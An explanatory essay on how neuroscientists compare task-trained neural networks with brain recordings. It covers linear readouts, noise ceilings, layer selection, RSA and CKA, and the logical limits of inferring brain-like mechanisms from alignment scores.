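# Do brain-like representations emerge from task training alone? What linear-readout scores can and cannot show

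## What is being tested when a network has never seen brain data?

Neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of how the brain processes images, sounds and language. In the most common form of this work, engineers first train a network to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text, without using any brain measurements. Researchers then compare the network's internal activity with recordings from people or animals that received the same pictures or sentences. If the network's activity predicts the recordings well, they often call the network "brain-like" and attribute the resemblance to the task. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) ask how far such a match has "organically emerged" from the training. They list work of this kind on vision, hearing, touch, movement, navigation and language.

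The example here is object recognition, the oldest and best-studied case. In monkeys and humans, it depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular places and angles. Activity across the population of IT neurons distinguishes a chair from a face even when the object moves, turns or changes size.

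### Two systems, one set of pictures

A picture enters a network as a grid of numbers, which then pass through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer therefore turns the previous layer's output *h* into φ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* contains the weights, *b* contains the constants, and φ is the nonlinear function. Training changes the weights and constants, which are usually called "the weights" for short. A unit's output for a given picture is its activation, and a layer's representation is the pattern of activations across its units for each picture. Likewise, the representation in IT is the pattern of activity across its neurons for each picture.

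The brain data in the example come from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed 5,760 pictures to two macaques with electrodes implanted in IT. The pictures were of computer-rendered objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and planes, at many positions, sizes and angles and against unrelated backgrounds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes the procedure in detail. The monkey kept its gaze on a small red dot while a picture a little smaller than a fist at arm's length appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 100. It earned a reward for holding its gaze through six to eight pictures, and the experimenters threw out presentations with larger eye movements. Because a neuron's response to the same picture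 varies, they showed every picture 47 times over several days. They counted the neurons' electrical pulses, called spikes, at each of 168 recording sites in IT between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

After averaging over the repeats, the experimenters have a table with 5,760 rows, one per picture, and 168 columns, one per site. The top layer of the network that Yamins and colleagues built had 1,250 units, so running the same pictures through it gives a second table with 5,760 rows and 1,250 columns. The rows of the two tables match picture for picture, but there are more units than sites, and no rule pairs a given unit with a given site. Any comparison of the tables has to work around this, usually by fitting a map from the network's columns to the brain's.

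### What the recordings measure

Recording methods differ in the kind of brain data they produce. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared networks with eight public datasets, and the table below includes one dataset of each type from those eight.

| Method | Quantity measured | One column of the brain's table | Example |
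|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Spikes of neurons near the electrode tip | One neuron or one recording site | THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset: 2 macaques; 22,248 images once each, 100 test images 30 times each |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by seconds | One voxel, here a block of tissue 1.8 mm on a side | Natural Scenes Dataset: 8 people; over 9,000 scenes each, up to three times |
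| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage on the scalp | One scalp channel at one moment | THINGS-EEG2: 10 people; 16,540 images 4 times each, 200 test images 80 times each |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic field outside the head | One sensor at one moment | THINGS-MEG: 4 people; 22,448 images, 200 of them repeated in each of 12 sessions |

Electrodes measure neurons most directly. Single-unit recordings isolate the spikes of one cell, while multi-unit recordings, like those in the running example, pool the spikes of several neighbouring cells. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* uses a dataset of each kind and describes the tradeoff between them. The isolated neurons came from the far end of IT, the highest level of the hierarchy. The multi-unit arrays sat mostly in parts of IT that surgeons can reach more easily, but they recorded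 responses to about ten times as many images per site.

A voxel, by contrast, contains many thousands of neurons, and fMRI measures something like their average. EEG and MEG track activity millisecond by millisecond, but every sensor mixes signals from wide stretches of cortex. The methods also differ in how repeatable their measurements are, which researchers express as a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much the responses vary when the same stimulus is repeated. For the datasets in the table, Gokce and colleagues report average ceilings of 0.98 for the electrodes, 0.55 for fMRI, 0.49 for EEG and 0.35 for MEG.

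A claim that a network "predicts the brain" can be about a few neurons, the blood supply of a block of tissue roughly two millimetres across, or the voltage at one point on the scalp. Researchers cannot always choose which of these to measure. Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* that vision researchers can often use invasive recordings from monkeys, whereas language research relies mainly on human volunteers and coarser, non-invasive methods.

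### Train, freeze, fit, test

With pictures and recordings in hand, the design has four steps.

1. Researchers train the network on its task. For object recognition this usually means giving it labelled photographs, measuring its errors, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, many times over.
2. They freeze the weights. Nothing inside the network changes from this point on.
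3. They run the experiment's pictures through the frozen network and, on one part of those pictures, fit a linear readout by regression. For each recording site, this is the weighted sum of a layer's activations that best reproduces the site's responses.
4. They use the readout to predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures, and compare the predictions with what the electrodes recorded.

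For one site in the example, the predicted response to picture *x* is *w*₁*m*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*m*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₁₂₅₀*m*₁₂₅₀(*x*) + *b*, where *m*₁(*x*) is the activation of the first unit for that picture and the *w*'s and *b* are the numbers fitted in step three. The alignment score is the accuracy of these predictions, usually corrected for noise and summarised over all sites. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) Yamins and colleagues found that their network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the responses of IT sites.

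The fourth step needs new pictures because a weighted sum with 1,250 adjustable terms can fit chance patterns in the pictures used to fit it. It also matters how much the new pictures differ from those. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, distinguish between predicting new measurements for the same stimuli, responses to new stimuli of the same kind, and responses to stimuli of a different kind. A researcher can generalize only to the population of stimuli from which the test set came. A score on rendered chairs and faces is therefore weaker evidence about street scenes than about similar renderings.

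A network that has gone through the first two steps is a task-trained network, which authors also call "goal-driven" or "task-optimised". A task objective alone set its weights, and no brain recordings entered the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The objective may use labels, as in the example, or a reward. It may also be self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the data themselves, as in next-word prediction. The comparison in steps three and four is a post hoc test because it happens after training.

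Brain data therefore enter through the readout. Yamins and colleagues write that before this final weighting, "we do not tune parameters using neural data at all". They also chose their network's parameters using a separate set of images, which shared no objects, categories or backgrounds with the test images.

Brain data can also enter in two smaller ways. First, someone must choose which of a network's layers to compare with IT. Gokce and colleagues pick the layer that best predicts the recordings, using only the data reserved for fitting. Second, anyone who compares hundreds of networks and keeps the one with the highest score has used the recordings to select a network, even without changing its weights. The readout is also large. In the main analyses of Gokce and colleagues, it uses 30,000 numbers per image, with a separate set of weights for each voxel or site. Even when a network has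 never been trained on brain data, its readout has, and the predictions come from the two together.

### The hypothesis

The recordings are kept out of steps one and two to test a hypothesis about where the brain's representations come from. The hypothesis is that, within some class of architectures, optimising a network for a task is enough to give its layers representations like those of the brain areas that support the task.

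"Enough" means that no further constraint from brain data is needed. The hypothesis can be true even though macaques don't grow up with a million labelled photographs, because it concerns the result of optimisation, not the process. Yamins and colleagues think of the brain's optimisation as an evolutionary and developmental process that selected for good recognition.

Yamins and colleagues describe two constraints, a functional one (recognising objects well) and a structural one (a layered hierarchy of simple operations), and conclude that neither is enough on its own. So when people say that brain-like representations emerge "from the task alone", they mean from the task together with a particular set of training images and an architecture that somebody chose, often with the visual system in mind.

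A high alignment score for one network cannot separate the contributions of these ingredients. The hypothesis is causal, but the score measures only how well two sets of responses correlate. Yamins and Nayebi, who favour the hypothesis, grant that it is "not obvious" how strongly such correlations support it. To isolate the task's contribution, researchers need to compare networks. One control is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Another is to vary only the task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares 23 networks that share an architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks.

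Researchers can instead build a brain-trained network by adjusting some or all of its internal weights to predict recordings. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* does this from the start, while Gokce and colleagues do it after task training. If the network then predicts the recordings well, this shows that its architecture can reproduce the brain's responses when fitted to them, but it does not show whether task training alone would have produced those responses.

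### Three meanings of "brain-like"

The meaning of the hypothesis depends heavily on the word "like" in "representations like those of the brain". Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, complain that the field has no clear criteria for when a model counts as brain-like. Some of the meanings they list concern how a network is built or trained, such as whether it has feedback connections or learns without labels. Three other meanings matter when comparing a network's activity with brain recordings.

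The weakest is that the same information is available. Availability depends on format as well as content. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of the retina, where a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog evoke different patterns of activity, so the information that tells them apart is there. But the patterns for cats in general and dogs in general are so entangled that no weighted sum could separate the two categories. They call information "explicit" when a downstream neuron could extract it by a simple operation such as a weighted sum. A linear readout tests for this kind of availability. If it succeeds, the network's layer contains what the IT site signals about the pictures, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

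A stronger meaning is that the layer has the same geometry or the same tuning as the brain area. Geometry is how similar or different the response patterns are for each pair of stimuli. Tuning is how the response of a single unit or neuron varies across stimuli. Suppose a brain area had just two neurons, one that fires in proportion to how animal-like an object is and one that fires in proportion to its size. Suppose also that a network layer has two units that carry the same quantities, but with the first amplified tenfold. A linear readout predicts both neurons perfectly by dividing the first unit's response by ten. Yet two objects of the same size that differ by one step in animal-likeness are one step apart in the brain area and ten steps apart in the layer. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would detect this difference, because it compares which pairs of stimuli evoke similar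 patterns in each system and fits no readout.

Tuning can differ even when geometry agrees. If the layer's two units compute the sum and the difference of animal-likeness and size, all distances between objects grow by the same factor, √2, so the arrangement keeps its shape. The readout is again perfect, but neither unit responds as either neuron does. Yamins and Nayebi call agreement up to a linear map (plus a constant) "weak alignment", and use "strong alignment" only when individual units match one to one, apart from their scale.

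The strongest meaning is that the network shares the brain's mechanism, computing its responses by the same steps. A convolutional network, like the one in the running example, applies identical filters at every position in the image. Cortex has no known way of copying one filter to every position, so on this point the mechanisms differ however well the responses agree. Feather and colleagues argue that two systems can produce the same behaviour from very different internal representations. Similarly, different computations can produce the same representation. The network still has some merit as a candidate mechanism, because it computes responses from raw images, working in the same direction as the visual system. Kriegeskorte and Douglas count models of this type among those that can test theories of brain computation, provided that researchers compare many of them.

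In practice, the meanings get mixed together. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), a project that ranks networks by their fit to brain data, assumes that the closer a network comes to the brain in function, the more its mechanisms will resemble the brain's. That may be true, but it is a further hypothesis. A linear readout cannot test it, because two networks that reach the same activations by different steps receive the same score.

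## How is an alignment score computed?

Computing a single alignment score from a frozen network and a table of recordings takes about eight operations. Researchers can do each one in different ways, and some of these choices change the score considerably even though the network stays the same.

Procedures for computing an alignment score vary. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes how Brain-Score tested networks on macaque recordings. Gokce and colleagues used a newer procedure to compare more than 600 networks.

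| Operation | Brain-Score in 2019 | Gokce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect responses | 2,560 pictures; 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT | Eight datasets with 135 to 70,000 stimuli |
| Compress the activations | Principal component analysis, 1,000 components | Random projection, 30,000 features |
| Choose a layer | The most predictive one | One per brain area, chosen without the test data |
| Fit the readout | Partial least squares, 25 components | Ridge regression |
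| Predict new responses | Ten rounds, each with a different 10% held out | One held-out test set |
| Compare | Correlation | Correlation divided by the noise ceiling |
| Summarise | Median over sites | Mean over an area's sites, then over subjects |

The overall Brain-Score of 2019 was the mean of four scores. Only two of them, the V4 and IT scores, are alignment scores. The other two measured how well a model predicted people's choices about which object a picture showed, and how well it predicted when the object's category becomes readable from IT.

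### Compressing the activations

A layer that applies 256 filters at 28 × 28 positions produces 200,704 activations per picture. With layers this large, fitting readouts for every layer of hundreds of networks is slow, so researchers usually compress the activations first.

In a random projection, each new feature is a weighted sum of all the activations, with random weights that stay the same for every picture. With enough of these features, the distances between pictures barely change. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions along which the activations vary most from picture to picture and keeps the first few. It discards a direction in which the pictures hardly differ, even if some IT site depends on it.

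Partial least squares (PLS) compresses the activations and fits the readout together. It finds weighted sums of the activations that vary with the neural responses, then predicts the responses from a small number of these sums. Unlike PCA and random projection, PLS uses the recordings to choose which directions to keep.

### Fitting the readout

Ridge regression finds the weights for one site by minimising

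Σᵢ ( *y*ᵢ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*m*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) )² + α Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th training picture, *y*ᵢ is the site's average response to it, *m*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the value of feature *j* for that picture, *w*ⱼ is the weight on that feature, and *b* is a constant. The first sum is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0 this is ordinary regression.

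Ordinary regression works poorly when there are more features than pictures. The smallest dataset that Gokce and colleagues use has 135 pictures, so with 30,000 features there are 135 equations for 30,000 unknown weights. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise, and most of them predict new responses badly.

An example shows why small weights are safer. Suppose there is one training picture, two features that both equal 1 for it, and a response of 2. Leaving out the constant, the weights (1, 1) and (1001, −999) both fit perfectly. For a nearly identical new picture with features 1.1 and 1.0, the first pair predicts a response of 2.1 and the second predicts 102.1. The penalty rules out solutions like the second.

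Researchers choose α by cross-validation, because too small a value lets the readout fit noise and too large a value suppresses real signal as well. They divide the training pictures into, say, five parts, fit the readout on four with each candidate α, predict the responses to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) takes the α with the highest average correlation over the five rounds and breaks ties in favour of the smaller value. Gokce and colleagues leave out one picture at a time.

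The penalty shrinks the readout most along directions in which the layer's activations vary little, because using them takes large weights. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) derives the expected error of a ridge readout for each principal direction of a layer as the product of two factors. The first is how much of the neural response lies along that direction. The second is how much error remains there after fitting on a given number of pictures, which depends on how the layer's variance is spread over its directions. A network can therefore score higher than another because its directions match the brain's better, or because the useful directions have large variance, so the readout needs fewer pictures to fit them.

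### Choosing the layer

A network may have dozens of layers, and it is rarely obvious which one to compare with IT. Kubilius and colleagues tried the layers and reported the most predictive one, except for their own network, CORnet-S, whose four blocks they had assigned to V1, V2, V4 and IT beforehand.

Each layer's score depends partly on chance, so the highest of many scores has probably benefited from good luck. If researchers use the same test data to choose the best layer and to report its score, the reported score will probably be too high.

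*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) measures how much picking the best layer inflates scores for language models and fMRI recordings. The scores come from RSA, but picking a maximum inflates them in the same way. Choosing the layer on some participants and scoring it on the others lowered scores by a median of 0.13, about a third of their original value. The drop varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model with a clear peak across layers, went from 0.565 to 0.557. Gemma-3-270M, a very small one, went from 0.278 to 0.011, so nearly all of its apparent resemblance to the brain came from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

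Claims about *which* layer matches best can also be wrong when researchers choose the layer on test data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports this problem in a related setting, where simple classifiers are trained on the layers of networks that process EEG signals. Choosing the layer on test data raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output only because of this choice.

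The remedy is nested cross-validation, which makes every choice using only the training data. Gokce and colleagues set the test pictures aside and split the rest into five parts. For each layer, they fit readouts on four parts and score them on the fifth, choosing α in a further inner loop. From then on, they use only the layer with the highest average score across subjects. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) also nests its choices, but picks a layer separately for each voxel. The resulting score is a fair measure of the network as a whole, but it doesn't describe any single layer.

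### Splitting the data

In each of ten rounds, Brain-Score fits the readout on 2,304 pictures and tests it on 256, with the mix of objects balanced across rounds. The test pictures therefore show objects that also appear in the fitting pictures, so a high score does not show how well the readout would do on a new object.

The size of the fitting set also affects the score, because fitting the readout on more data raises the score of an unchanged network. If Brain-Score used 60% of its pictures for fitting, or 1,536, scores would probably drop. In recordings made during stories or films, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies in both the fitting and test sets. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) therefore keeps each passage or story entirely in one set.

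### Correcting for noise

The raw correlation between predicted and recorded responses depends on both the network and the quality of the recordings. To separate these effects, researchers estimate the noise ceiling from repeated presentations of the same pictures.

Suppose the repeatable part of a site's response, the signal, has a variance of 2 across pictures, and the noise left after averaging all the repeats has a variance of 1. An experimenter splits the repeats at random into two halves and averages each half. Each average uses half as many repeats, so its noise variance is 2. The two averages have only the signal in common, so the correlation between them is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. This is the split-half correlation, which the experimenter can measure without knowing the signal or the noise.

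The full average is less noisy than either half. Its reliability, the share of its variance that is signal, is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists devised for mental tests, gives the same number directly from the split-half correlation *r*:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.00 / 1.50 = 0.67

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows that the correlation between a perfect model's predictions and the averaged response is the square root of the reliability, here √0.67 = 0.82. This ceiling is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements, while a perfect model predicts the signal without noise.

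If a network's readout reaches a raw correlation of 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.82 = 0.49. Squaring it gives 0.24, so the readout accounts for 24% of the explainable variance (the variance that is signal). The same result can be reported as any of the following numbers, depending on the convention.

| Quantity reported | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | measured | 0.40 |
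| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Raw squared correlation | 0.40² | 0.16 |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.16 / 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Correlation divided by reliability (an error) | 0.40 / 0.67 | 0.60 |

The last row leaves out the square root. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, a note on this error, reports that published work most often interprets split-half reliability this way. The error makes the ceiling too low, so networks look closer to the ceiling than they are.

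The other rows are all legitimate, but readers cannot compare them with one another. Yamins and colleagues reported 48.5% of explainable variance for IT. For a single site, that corresponds to a corrected correlation of √0.485 = 0.70, which is higher than a corrected correlation of 0.60 even though 48.5% looks lower. Even papers that use the same software, Brain-Score, can report different measures. Kubilius and colleagues give correlations, whereas *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compares networks on V2 neurons by noise-corrected explained variance.

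Some papers use R² for a stricter measure than squared correlation. They divide the mean squared prediction error by the variance of the responses and subtract the result from one. If predictions have the right pattern but the wrong scale, their correlation with the responses is unaffected, but this R² is lower and can be negative.

### Which estimate of the ceiling?

Split-half correlation is one of several ways to estimate a ceiling, and the choice matters because correcting a score means dividing it by the estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods. It derives formulas for the expected behaviour of four, analyses the fifth less fully, and checks the results on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and on real fMRI and EEG data.

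The first two methods in the table are for models that predict the average over repeats, where the ceiling rises towards 1 as the number of repeats grows. The other three are for models that predict a single recording, such as the response to one presentation or the response of one person who watched a film once. In that case, the ceiling depends only on how noisy one such recording is.

| Method | Procedure | If every repeat has the same signal | If the signal differs between repeats |
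|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman-Brown | Correlate the averages of two random halves and correct | Accurate, for an even number of equally noisy repeats | Too low; the gap shrinks as repeats increase |
| Across-trial variance | Estimate the noise from the spread across repeats and subtract it from the total variance | Accurate | Too low; the gap shrinks as repeats increase |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate one repeat with the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Too low, however many repeats |
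| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlate one repeat with the average of all, itself included | Usually approaches the ceiling from above | Too low once there are enough repeats |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Predict one repeat from the others by regression | Lower bound | Lower bound; could reach the ceiling with enough data |

The main issue is whether the signal is the same in every repeat. When the "repeats" are different people, the signal in a given voxel differs because their brains differ in anatomy and organisation. Maier and colleagues note that the signal can also vary within one person, for example if a picture evokes a different response once it is familiar. The methods then treat a real but variable response as noise, so the ceiling is too low and the corrected score is too high. Researchers who use leave-one-out prediction often report networks that score above the ceiling, which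 should be impossible. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may result from the usual way of extrapolating the method to an unlimited number of people.

The estimates can also be too high. Noise that several repeats share, such as a slow drift within one scanning run, looks like signal and raises every estimate. The two methods for averages are also biased upwards when there are few stimuli and the signal is weak.

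For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend the across-trial variance method, and advise treating the result as a lower bound if the signal may vary. For single responses with a constant signal, leave-one-out correlation and trial-to-mean correlation usually bracket the ceiling. If the signal varies, they recommend using the highest leave-one-out estimate, chosen on separate validation data. When only a lower bound is available, they suggest reporting the score as an interval from the uncorrected value to the corrected value, with the corrected value capped at 1. In the worked example, if 0.82 were only a lower bound on the ceiling, the score would be 0.40 to 0.49.

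Their data did not include recordings from implanted electrodes. With 47 repeats per picture, as in the macaque experiment of Yamins and colleagues, the shortfall for averaged responses should be small. It could be larger in fMRI datasets that show each picture only two or three times. A shortfall affects claims that a network has reached the ceiling. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, for example, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on video from cameras worn by young children and recorded which layer first reached the ceiling for each visual area. If the ceiling for an area is too low, the network appears to reach it at too early a layer.

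### Averaging over sites and subjects

An experiment yields one corrected correlation per site, and researchers must combine these into a single score. Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies errors. At a site with a ceiling of 0.2, for example, an error of 0.05 in the raw correlation becomes 0.25 after correction. Many studies therefore drop unreliable data. For one additional test, Kubilius and colleagues kept only the 86 of 288 neurons whose responses were most consistent, and Gokce and colleagues excluded the noisiest participants from one EEG dataset. The resulting score describes the sites that were measured reliably, which may not be typical of the area.

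The score also depends on how results are averaged. Brain-Score takes the median over sites. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* sets negative correlations to zero, squares the rest, takes the median over each person's voxels, and then takes the mean over people. Squaring an average correlation does not give the average squared correlation. For example, two sites with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5, whose square is 0.25, but the mean of their squares is 0.34.

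### Comparisons without a readout

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers calculate how different a layer's activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, often as one minus the correlation between the two patterns. They do the same for the brain area. With 100 pictures, this gives two lists of 4,950 dissimilarities. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation.

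Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs. First, researchers subtract each unit's average activation, so that only differences between stimuli remain. For stimuli *i* and *j*, they then multiply the two patterns unit by unit and add up the products, which gives a similarity *K*ᵢⱼ for the layer and *L*ᵢⱼ for the brain area. The score, in its common linear form, is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √( Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ² )

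where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*. It is 1 if the two tables of similarities are the same up to a scaling factor, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Like RSA, CKA registers when one unit is amplified relative to the others, which a readout can undo.

### Why a linear map?

If the only aim were to predict brain activity, a more flexible map, such as a small neural network between the layer and the recordings, might do better than a linear one. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual reasons for using a linear map and finds some stronger than others.

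The best reason to use a linear map is that a more flexible one could give different layers similar scores. Suppose researchers want to know whether an early or a late layer is more like inferior temporal cortex (IT). A sufficiently flexible map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, so both would predict IT about equally well. In the extreme case, the map could predict IT from raw pixels without using the network. A linear map can only compute weighted sums of a layer's features, so any more complicated computation has to come from the task-trained network. Linear maps also need less data to fit.

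A second common argument, from biology, is that the next brain area could use information that is linearly available. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this supports maps from brain activity to a feature, whereas an alignment score uses a map from the network to the brain. They add that real neurons probably read out information sparsely and nonlinearly, and that a linear map can exploit signals no neuron could. In fMRI, for instance, coarse biases across the voxels of V1 reveal the orientation of a pattern, although the cells that compute orientation are organised on a much finer scale.

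The third argument is that linear weights are easy to interpret, since each shows how much a feature contributes. This works for a few named features, such as "face" or "vertical line", but works poorly for thousands of correlated network units under a ridge penalty, which spreads weight across units that carry similar information.

A linear map is sometimes a poor choice. Blood flow is not a simple weighted sum of neural activity, so a linear map to fMRI may favour features that resemble the fMRI signal over features that match the neurons. Ivanova and colleagues also see no theoretical reason to require a linear map when the goal is to simulate a brain area as accurately as possible, so that experiments can be tried on a computer first. Gokce and colleagues separate this goal from comparing networks. They use linear readouts for the comparison and test a more flexible readout separately.

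Ivanova and colleagues would replace the linear/nonlinear distinction with a measure of how complex the map is, such as the number of fitted parameters, the length of its shortest description, or the number of stimuli needed to fit it well. If two networks predict a brain area equally well, the one that needs the simpler map may be the better match. A linear readout with 30,000 weights for every voxel is a complex map by the first of these measures.

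## What is gained by keeping brain data out of training?

Suppose that two networks, one trained on IT recordings and the other only on labelled photographs, each predict half of the explainable variance in IT's responses to new pictures. Their equal scores are evidence for different things.

The brain-trained network's score shows that its architecture can reproduce the recorded responses. Given enough data, a flexible network would probably learn to do this whether IT had been shaped by recognising objects, guiding the hands or something else. The network does predict responses to new pictures, but this confirms only a description of how these neurons respond and doesn't explain why they respond that way.

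The task-trained network received no information about IT during training. If recognising objects shaped IT's code, the network should match IT anyway, but it could have learned to recognise objects in a completely different way, which would have counted against the hypothesis. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that the similarity between the two systems "so did not have to be". The comparison can still test the hypothesis if the recordings are older than the network, as long as nobody used them to build it.

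### "Why" questions

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) describes how networks trained without brain data can help explain why brains work the way they do. Researchers optimise networks for a task that people perform, then test when the networks resemble people in behaviour or brain activity. If a property appears in networks optimised for one task but not in otherwise identical networks optimised for another, the first task is a plausible reason for the brain to have that property too. A network trained on brain recordings cannot explain the property this way, because it would learn the property from the recordings regardless of why the brain has it.

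Face recognition is an example. People recognise upside-down faces much worse than upright ones, and the difference is smaller for other objects. The brain may process faces in a special way, or people may have had more practice at telling faces apart. Yovel and colleagues trained networks to identify equal numbers of human faces and individual birds of one species. Turning the pictures upside down worsened recognition of both about equally, which suggests that practice explains the effect in people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNNs are deep neural networks, which have many layers), object that people show a larger effect for faces even when they are experts in another category. Yovel and colleagues suggest that bird watchers still have more practice with faces than with birds, but this needs testing.

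The method also depends on good controls. De Vries and colleagues found that a network trained to classify objects sorted colours into categories, somewhat as people do, but one trained to classify scenes did not. Bowers and colleagues point out that an untrained network in the same study also showed some of the effect, so learning to recognise objects may explain only part of it.

### The logical objection

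Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the field often commits a logical fallacy when it reasons from good predictions to shared mechanisms. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

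The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin reject premise 1 and show that researchers don't consistently believe it either. Premise 1 implies that a model that fails to do what humans do will not correlate with human data. Yet a network that correlates well can mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes that people cannot see. Researchers respond by trying to improve the network rather than concluding that the correlation was never there.

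Guest and Martin think the converse of premise 1 is true, that a model that does what humans do will correlate with the data. But inferring from this converse and an observed correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Each clock's reading perfectly predicts the other's, but nobody could learn about the gears by studying the chip. Very different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

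The clock example shows that good prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a shared task explains the match. The clocks agree because people built both to tell the time, and someone who inferred this from their agreement would be right. Still, agreement alone does not establish a common purpose. For example, Guest and Martin cite a report that neural activity in mice correlates with cryptocurrency prices.

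### Inference to the best explanation

The common reply is that scientists usually infer the theory that best explains the data instead of deducing one from it, and that this inference gets stronger as they rule out rivals. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* illustrates the fallacy with Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he gets up early. A foul mood today doesn't prove that he got up early, because other things may upset him too, but it is some evidence that he did. The evidence is stronger if he is rarely in a foul mood on days when he doesn't get up early.

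Guest and Martin accept part of this reply. They recommend that researchers frame their arguments as inference to the best explanation, which they note has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But they worry that the field may not yet have the good candidate explanations this method requires.

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | brain-like) / P(score | not brain-like)

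The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose every candidate network has features that describe pictures well, but only some represent pictures as the brain does. The table uses invented numbers for two thresholds that a network's alignment score might reach.

| | Easy threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like networks that reach it | 90% | 90% |
| Other good networks that reach it | 80% | 10% |
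| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 9 |
| Probability of being brain-like, if it was 50% before | 53% | 90% |
| Probability of being brain-like, if it was 20% before | 22% | 69% |

Reaching the easy threshold barely changes the probability, even though nearly all brain-like networks reach it. It would take 19 independent easy tests to provide as much evidence as the hard one. Alignment scores on similar sets of pictures are not independent, because a network that does well on one set for the wrong reason will probably do well on the next for the same reason.

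Keeping brain data out of training makes a strong test of a hypothesis possible, but does not guarantee one. Suppose the hypothesis is that recognising objects shaped IT. A network trained on IT recordings would predict IT responses well whether or not this is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio can be much higher for a task-trained network, but only if such a network would probably predict IT responses badly when the hypothesis is false.

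### The dispute over benchmarks

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that models can too easily pass the usual tests for the wrong reasons. They dispute the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision and question the assumption that human vision is optimised for classifying objects.

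Bowers and colleagues distinguish between prediction-based experiments, which measure how well a network predicts responses to pictures that differ in many ways at once, and controlled experiments, which change one property and compare the results. The macaque pictures in Brain-Score vary in size, position and orientation, but the benchmark gives one score for all the pictures, so it cannot show how the network or IT handles any of these properties. One of its behavioural datasets came from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to isolate the role of shape, but Brain-Score averaged over those conditions too.

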